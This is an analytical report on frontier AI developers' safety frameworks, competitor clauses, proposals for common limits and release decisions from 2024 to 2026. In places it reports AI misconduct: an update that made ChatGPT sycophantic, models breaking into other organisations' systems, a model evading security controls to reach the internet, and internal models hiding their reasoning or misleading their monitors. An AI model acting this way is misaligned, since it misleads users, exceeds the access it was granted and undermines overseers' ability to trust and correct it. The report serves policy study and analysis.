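From the start, Anthropic's pledge included an exception that let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Anthropic rewrote the exception a year later.

| | September 2023 | From October 2024 |
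|---|---|---|
| The rival | "A clearly bad actor" | Any other frontier developer |
| What the rival is doing | Advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posing a serious risk |
| Why Anthropic may loosen its rules | AI would help to stop the rival | The added risk from Anthropic "would be small" |
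| Role of government | Anthropic consults it before acting | Anthropic urges it to regulate |

The 2023 exception described something close to a war, whereas the 2024 exception described a less careful rival catching up, an ordinary event in a market where leads last a few months. From then on, the pledge firmly bound Anthropic only while its rivals were either behind it or equally cautious. Many readers probably missed the clause because, as GovAI points out, it was in a footnote.

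Anthropic also made smaller changes. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models one level lower. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it applied a new security standard to its strongest model, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in its change log that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the filters, which does not require anyone to steal the model. The explanation is reasonable, but changing the standard so soon before having to meet it invites doubt about the company's motives.

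### Competitor clauses at other companies

Neither OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, nor Google DeepMind's, from 2024, had a competitor clause. Both companies added one between February and April 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, and all three compared a model's risk with what was already available. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found that at least six of the thirteen developers with frameworks explicitly or implicitly measured risk against their competitors' models.

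OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It applies when another developer has a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that risk on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
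- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The last condition sets a minimum standard, which Anthropic's clause did not. If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, none would become less careful than the least careful among them, but the others could all drop to just above that company's level.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It deleted that line in September but still says some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It may also reduce the security around a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

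Meta's threshold takes other models into account, counting a model as critical only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies each had a model that could help a terrorist make the same weapon, neither model would be critical, because the terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

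### A baseline that keeps rising

All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Williams and colleagues think this is generally a sensible way to assess a model, since absolute risk is very hard to measure, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

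OpenAI uses a fixed baseline when it asks whether a model gives a novice more help with a weapon than the tools of 2021 did. If a developer instead compares its model with a competitor's latest one, the baseline moves, and the total risk can grow a great deal.

In an invented example, the AI models available today create a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Four companies each release two models a year. Each company may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth, and every release raises it by the full tenth.

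| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Increase over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.100% | 0.110% | 1.1 times |
| 8th | 0.195% | 0.214% | 2.1 times |
| 16th | 0.418% | 0.459% | 4.6 times |
| 24th | 0.895% | 0.985% | 9.8 times |

After three years the risk is almost ten times higher (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8), although no company has broken its rule. If the companies had compared every model with today's risk and allowed at most a doubling, the eighth release would have failed the test. The rule permits this rise but doesn't make it inevitable, since better safeguards could also reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business.

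### When a rival's carelessness matters

The companies' reasoning is strongest when an attacker knows that a dangerous model is available and can easily use it. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, blocking that explanation in a paid service prevents little.

Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes attackers know which model is the most dangerous, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, for example, and would benefit if that chatbot became less strict.

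The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because accidents increase with the number of users. If a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million, a small company with 10 million users would harm 10 people. A company with 500 million users that copied those safeguards would harm 500 more, none of whom would have been hurt by the small company's product. Bad medical advice and harm to vulnerable users both follow this pattern.

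Loss of control may be worse still. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2 percent, assuming the escapes are independent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

A company also has to know what its rival has done. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold in May 2025, so it would have had even more trouble judging another company's model. Outsiders cannot see some safeguards, and companies keep others secret. A developer under commercial pressure can therefore overestimate a rival's model, underestimate the rival's safeguards, and lower its own as a result.

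### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argued that one company cannot keep the total risk low alone. If a careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

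| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if safeguards are not ready, unless the competitor clause applies | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation to the industry |
| Models that can replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risk from misalignment | No such threshold |
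| Existing protections against biological and chemical weapons | Required, unless the competitor clause applies | Required whatever rivals do |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards specified for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards specified for the next level only |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

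Anthropic cut only future safeguards, which would have cost the most, and did not lower any already in place. Its new promise on weapons was unconditional, and so firmer than the old one, which rivals' behaviour could have cancelled.

GovAI also notes that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters even if every company is willing to match the others. Two companies with the old policy would both begin with strong safeguards and have no reason to weaken them, whereas two with the new policy could each wait indefinitely for the other to act first. However, the old arrangement would break down once a third company ignored it.

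Part of the pause pledge remains in an appendix. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay a model that passes its threshold for automated AI research in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic does not promise to wait if a close rival is careless, which is the situation it says it expects and the one in which a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

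Anthropic's third promise is to make a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, though it says it will not necessarily delay a model to do this. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expects these commitments about competitors to do little good or harm, partly because companies know little about one another's safeguards.

### Goals, reports and later amendments

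The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of Anthropic's goals. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to build an internal system that could find ways round the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing the system with its public bounty programmes from April to September. Achievable goals can therefore produce results, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

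Risk reports cover decisions that the old policy handled through the pause pledge. In them, Anthropic must explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. If it thinks industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. An outside review is required only for a model that has passed the automated research threshold, and only if the report's public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one.

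Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. In April, it stated that it could still pause whenever it thought it should, and it gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes slightly strengthened outside oversight.

The May amendment raised the capability a model needed to cross the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but lowered the damage required. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately well-funded team with expert support cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. From May, it had to be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage needed only to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

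In July, Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research. The threshold would not count as crossed if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic also stopped giving every employee with regular clearance completely unredacted risk reports. At least 200 employees still receive them, and the rest see a version with few redactions. Anthropic cited security, but the change means fewer insiders can notice if a public report leaves out something important.

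### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Karnofsky had argued for the change since February 2025. His first reason was that he thought no fast-moving company could reach the security target. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. If they did, the company would have had to pause, perhaps for years, or restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

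The pledge also put pressure on Anthropic's judgment. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, the company would have to slow down or stop, which might badly damage it. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be good enough. He does not think this led to any unreasonable decisions, but he worried that it might.

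On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out involved more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold. A critic could argue that Anthropic dropped the threshold as its models approached it. Karnofsky could reply that a threshold with such heavy consequences had become too hard to judge honestly. Both accounts can be true, and both suggest that keeping the pledge would soon have become a burden.

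Karnofsky's third argument is about cases where a company can neither show that a risk is low nor prove that it is high. Suppose the evidence fits any chance of disaster between one in a thousand and one in ten. A company cannot honestly call that risk low, but it cannot convince a sceptical government that it is high either. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop at that point. Karnofsky expects that outsiders would have thought Anthropic alarmist, while its competitors gained investors and recruits.

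This is a strong argument against one company pausing alone to warn the world, but a weaker one about what a careful company should do, because doubt about a dangerous product is usually a reason to hold it back. Regulators do not let a drug company sell a medicine merely because nobody has proved it harmful. Karnofsky accepts that principle for the industry as a whole, and he compares the rules he would like governments to enforce to those for medicines, but he rejects Anthropic binding itself to such rules unilaterally. He can imagine situations in which a lone pause would be right, but he does not trust himself to define them in advance.

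### Broken reliance and lost credibility

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main purpose of these policies, although he concedes that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had made a binding commitment. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in the company because it let the commitment appear more binding than it was and did not correct the misunderstanding. Others maintain that the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

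The complaint is most serious when it comes from people who acted on the pledge. A researcher might have joined Anthropic because of it, or a lawmaker might have thought regulation less urgent. They cannot go back and decide differently. If the company knew they were relying on the main text, pointing to an exception in a footnote is a poor answer.

A broken pledge also makes the next one less useful. In the economic models of repeated races, companies hold back only if they can see or trust that others are doing the same. If a company revises its promises when they become hard to keep, its rivals have little reason to slow down because of them. The critics can therefore accept everything Karnofsky says about the old policy's faults and still think that correcting them wasn't worth the trust Anthropic lost.

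They can also argue that Anthropic could have kept its pledge until it needed the exception, then told its staff, its board and the authorities plainly that its work was no longer safe. When METR proposed such policies in 2023, it suggested that any company using an exception make such a statement. Karnofsky thinks the announcement would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other companies that they could drop such commitments without consequences. He also thinks staff could not pursue two incompatible sets of goals, one based on what would make the risk very low and the other on what they could achieve.

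GovAI's assessment, which represents its two authors and not the whole organisation, moved from negative to cautiously positive. They say that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a report will cause far less scandal than breaking the pledge. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest change of policy to a promise the company would not keep, or to an exception that gives it a reason to argue that it adds little to the danger.

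They approve partly because of Anthropic's new risk reports, since no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They are unhappy that Anthropic sets its own goals and largely assesses its own work. They suggest it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective rules can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for them.

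Distrust of Anthropic persisted after it rewrote its safety commitments. In November 2026, the company delayed its next model although no pledge required it to. Even so, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once considered its closest ally.

### Proposals for common limits

By the autumn of 2026, leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for limits that would apply to everyone. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and talks with China on safety. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, but the other two need partners.

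Later that month, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the accord relies on the industry to regulate itself and that Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law. According to Mathur, developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training as well as release. The law would also limit how far AI systems could improve their successors. In effect, every developer would face the kind of constraint that Anthropic had removed from its own policy nine months earlier. This is consistent with the company's argument that such rules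 make sense only if they bind everyone. Amodei still calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get ahead.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different mechanism on 22 November. Developers would agree not to exceed a set level of capability until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a new way to monitor models without relying on their written reasoning. Altman supported the idea, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki named no initial limit or starting date.

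Pachocki suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI usually reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. On a fixed sample of the company's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he does not know what they would be.

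Developers can measure perplexity during training, before anyone uses the model, but Exame identifies two difficulties. Companies use different data, so their figures are not comparable, and later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. An independent body could solve the first problem by testing every model on the same secret text. The second is harder to solve, because a developer could stop just short of the limit and then improve the model in other ways. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

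Under a common limit, a company would no longer fear falling behind other signatories, but it would still fear falling behind companies that had not signed. The accord's signatories are all American, and their lead over Chinese developers is short. Together they could slow down for longer than any one of them could alone, but without an agreement with China they would eventually have to choose between slowing down and keeping their lead.

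### What competition law allows

A company that delays its own model makes no agreement with anyone, so it faces little risk under competition law. Pachocki's proposal is riskier because a court could treat it as the kind of agreement to restrict output that Felstead describes, even if the developers had good reasons for it.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that prevented engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society defended the rule on safety grounds, arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court held that competitors may not legally restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

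An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend legally than a shared ceiling on capability, which would limit the main thing the companies compete on. Developers therefore have a legal reason to prefer the mildest forms of cooperation, even if stronger forms would reduce the danger more. Felstead's proposed exemptions and official guidance would help, but the companies cannot provide these themselves.

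A law that set the limits directly would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. At the end of November 2026, it was unclear whether such a law would pass. The Straits Times reported that the Democrats' midterm victories could lead to new efforts to pass safety rules, but that Trump opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

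## What companies did when a risk conflicted with a release

Until a law sets common limits, each developer decides whether a risk justifies delaying a release. Enough is now public about some decisions from 2024 to 2026 to show what was at stake and who made them. These decisions are not a representative sample, because companies announce their own restraint, while news of an overruled warning usually comes from unhappy employees, often months later. They therefore cannot show how often companies put a release ahead of safety, but they do show which kinds of risk have been enough to hold a model back.

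### When speed won

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Unnamed employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

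OpenAI published its results in August and rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other risks it tracked. The rushed tests probably didn't miss a catastrophic ability. But if the tests had gone badly, managers would have found out only days before a release date they did not want to move.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company said that automation had made testing faster. Automation can speed up tests that already exist, but it is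 a weaker answer to the GPT-4 tester's concern about abilities that took people two months to find.

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the ratings weakened the influence of an older training signal that had kept flattery in check.

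Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the good results. The company launched the update, began to withdraw it three days later, and said that the decision to launch had been wrong.

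Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this mistake, because the company could measure approval but not the harm. OpenAI later promised to let doubts of this kind block a launch even when the numbers were good. It could withdraw the update easily because the previous version was ready to go back into service, but anyone who had already acted on bad advice could not undo that as easily.

### The uses Anthropic refused

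In February 2026, the US Defense Department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly refused the day before, arguing that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons alone.

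President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

The contract was worth about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, but the label was a much greater financial threat. Anthropic challenged it in court, where its finance chief said the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. No such loss is visible in total revenue, which rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Claude also reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps just after the refusal, so the dispute brought Anthropic some new customers even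 though it lost others.

Unlike the others, this case was about a customer's use of existing models and did not delay a new one. No accident prompted it. Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so a company can accept a large commercial risk over something its framework does not cover.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic withheld its model Mythos, which is very good at finding weaknesses in software, from February to June. This was the longest delay of the year, and it came before the security incidents that made AI safety front-page news. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The estimate is his own, and he made it while defending his company's record. An unauthorised group still got access to Mythos during the delay, on the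 day in April when Anthropic announced it.

OpenAI paused some training in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, starting on 3 September, with restrictions on the model's hacking abilities.

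In a second pause later that month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI said it had also paused evaluation, at a "real competitive cost" that it did not quantify, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards, as *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports.

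On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns from OpenAI's researchers, and says the company had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, later told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and that its alignment had not progressed enough. He cited the decision as evidence that OpenAI was "not racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

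Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had overruled its testers' doubts about sycophancy. It may have learned from that mistake, but its circumstances had also changed. By September 2026, another uncontrolled model would have been its third publicised failure in a few months. Shelving the update also cost less than cancelling a whole generation would have, since customers had only just received GPT-6 Astra.

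*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, reported warnings from staff at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. It said some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and some insiders wanted new training to stop. Employees also feared that their leaders would put profit first, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

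### Six weeks and fourteen days

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November came before the model existed. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He said that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

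Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. Most of the cost will therefore come later, when the next model reaches customers at least six weeks late. As a rough estimate, if the new model would raise annual sales of $81 billion by 10 percent, six weeks without it would cost about $0.9 billion (81 × 0.10 × 6/52), compared with third-quarter revenue of nearly $17 billion. The loss would be larger if a rival used the gap to win customers permanently.

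Outsiders never saw the original November date, so Tech Trenches argues that they cannot check whether a delay took place. There are some reasons to believe it did. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to put off pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its model weights, and Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. One reader of StanislavKrym's post thought an employee would expose a fake delay. Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm the dates if their access covers training schedules.

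The October filing also helps in judging Anthropic's motive, because it shows that the company had made the decision before Mills published the employees' warnings and before it listed its shares. Neither event can have caused the decision, though they may have influenced when Amodei chose to write about it. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly coincide with product launches and financing events. This is weak evidence because such events were so frequent. Between the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and the share listing on 19 November, every date was within 17 days of a launch, the filing or the listing.

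Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

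Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes for the law. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so Anthropic loses only the new model's advantage over it for two weeks. The rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. A better method for catching errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could be safety research or a way to build a more capable model. The rule makes sense as a trial of whether such a wait is workable, but it will hardly slow the company down.

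Anthropic has also put the general release of some newer models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Tech Trenches. The hold may cost it more in the short run than the training delay, because those models already exist and customers would pay for them.

### The decisions compared

The table leaves out restraint that a government imposed, such as the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

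| Decision | Risk | Commercial stake | Who decided, and what prompted it | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launched after about a week of testing, May 2024 | Missing a catastrophic ability | A launch one day before Google's conference | OpenAI's leaders, who had set the date in advance | Bad publicity two months later |
| Shorter testing, reported April 2025 | Missing a dangerous ability | Keeping pace with rivals' releases | OpenAI, under competitive pressure according to its testers | Bad publicity |
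| Sycophantic update launched, April 2025 | Harm to users' judgment and mental health | An update that users liked | OpenAI, relying on user ratings over testers' doubts | Withdrawal after three days |
| Military uses refused, February 2026 | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | A contract worth up to $200 million | Amodei, after a government ultimatum | Loss of federal business, with billions more at risk |
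| Mythos withheld, February to June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Sales of a leading model | Anthropic, after seeing what the model could do | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| Training pause, August 2026 | Cyberattacks and loss of control | The release of Astra | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident and early tests | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest run |
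| Training pause, September 2026 | Loss of control | Progress on its strongest models | OpenAI, after a model evaded its controls | "Real", but undisclosed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | An improved flagship model | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | Sales from the improvement |
| Pretraining delayed, announced November 2026 | Theft of weights and misalignment | The next generation of Claude | Anthropic, which says no incident prompted it | At least six weeks |

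The companies decided all of these cases themselves, usually through leaders who are also responsible for revenue. The three cases in which a company chose speed are all from OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and every case of restraint is from 2026. Developers may have become more careful as their models became more dangerous, or they may have overruled warnings in 2026 that have not leaked yet.

### What the cases of restraint have in common

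By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, according to KTVU. Google disclosed its May incident in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan source. If that count is right, a public incident was not enough to make Google stop releasing models, though the count does not show how thoroughly Google tested them or whether it restricted access. A public incident was not necessary for restraint either, since Anthropic withheld Mythos months before any of these incidents became public. OpenAI's two pauses are the clearest cases of an incident leading directly to restraint.

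The kind of risk is a better guide to when companies held back. Leaving aside the military dispute, every case of restraint in the table concerned cyberattacks, loss of control or the theft of a model, and none concerned fraud, false medical advice or lost jobs. Anthropic's explanation is that the danger is in those first areas. Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, told MPs that the immediate risk was "definitely in the cyber domain" and that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month, LBC reports.

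A developer that cared only about money and one that cared only about severe harm would have made many of the same choices in 2026. When a model breaks into a company's computers, the victim can identify the developer, hire lawyers and talk to the press, so the developer bears a large share of the harm. Stolen weights are a direct loss to the developer. By contrast, a thousand people who each receive slightly worse medical advice may never find out. Anthropic's biological weapons filters are better evidence of concern about severe harm, because Anthropic built them to prevent a harm that it would hardly bear itself.

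Companies have occasionally held a product back because of everyday harms. In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but did not release it to the general public because of the risk of impersonation. However, Voice Engine was a minor product that OpenAI did not depend on for revenue.

The companies mostly held back future models while they kept selling current ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, according to Tech Trenches. Selling a model the company believes is safe while delaying one it doesn't is not hypocritical. But these decisions do not yet show what a company would do if caution left it with nothing new to sell for half a year.

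Their timing may also have depended on rivals. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that American developers had made it harder for Chinese companies to train on their models' answers, and so felt further ahead of them. The same reader thought that OpenAI's troubles in the autumn had slowed it about as much as Anthropic's delay had slowed Anthropic. This is an outsider's speculation, but it fits what the economic models predict when a lead grows or a rival slows down.

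### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, from $91.88 to $106.45, on the day Amodei published his essay. The gain added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. Some commentators saw the gain as a reward for caution. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) mentions the view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. If investors reward delay, commercial pressure is much less of an obstacle to safety than it is in the economic models.

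Too much else happened that day to draw this conclusion:

- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had delayed no model, rose by 11.9 and 10.1 percent.
- Traders speculated that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations.
- The stock's addition to MSCI's indexes obliged index funds to buy.
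- Technology shares rose in general. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gained 7.4 percent.

Alphabet's gain is hard to interpret in any case, because a delay at Anthropic is good news for Google.

When the essay came out, investors who had read the October filing had also known for five weeks that pretraining would start late. They may still have learned something from the essay, such as how seriously Amodei took the matter.

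Anthropic's stock was already volatile. It reached $115.10 on its first day, fell below its offer price of $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. By the Friday before the essay, it had climbed 24 percent from that low. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that it gained about 11 percent that day alone. It kept rising, to $122.18 on 3 December. An analyst at the investment bank Baird began covering the company that week with a recommendation to buy, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

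To test whether an announcement moved a share price, economists subtract the market's movement from that day's change and compare the result with the share's usual daily changes. The 30th of November was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading, so there was hardly any record of its usual changes. Probably neither the rise that day nor the fall on 24 November, when Mills reported the employees' fears, is much evidence of how investors viewed safety. Anyone who reads the rise as approval of safety would also have to explain the fall, which might have been investors selling because of the danger.

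A gain of $190 billion is also far too large to be explained by six weeks of training, which would cost about $0.9 billion in the example above. Still, executives who fear that announcing a delay would crash their shares now have Anthropic as a counterexample.

### Self-restraint or selective restraint

On a favourable reading, developers can restrain themselves. Anthropic gave up part of its lead with Mythos without a public incident forcing it to, defied its own government over surveillance and weapons, and delayed a model in the same year that it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI shelved a finished model because its researchers were worried. None of this should happen in a simple race between close rivals, which suggests that the convictions of founders and staff matter, or that a reputation for caution is worth more than it is in models of such a race.

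On an unfavourable reading, companies restrain themselves only over the most visible risks, for short periods they choose, and when they can absorb the commercial loss. The sycophancy case fits this reading best. The harm was spread over many users, the testers could not measure it, and OpenAI released the update and fixed it afterwards. Releasing first and fixing later is reasonable for many everyday harms, because a developer learns more from a week of real use than from months of testing. It is not reasonable when the harm is hard to notice, because nobody tells the company that something needs fixing.

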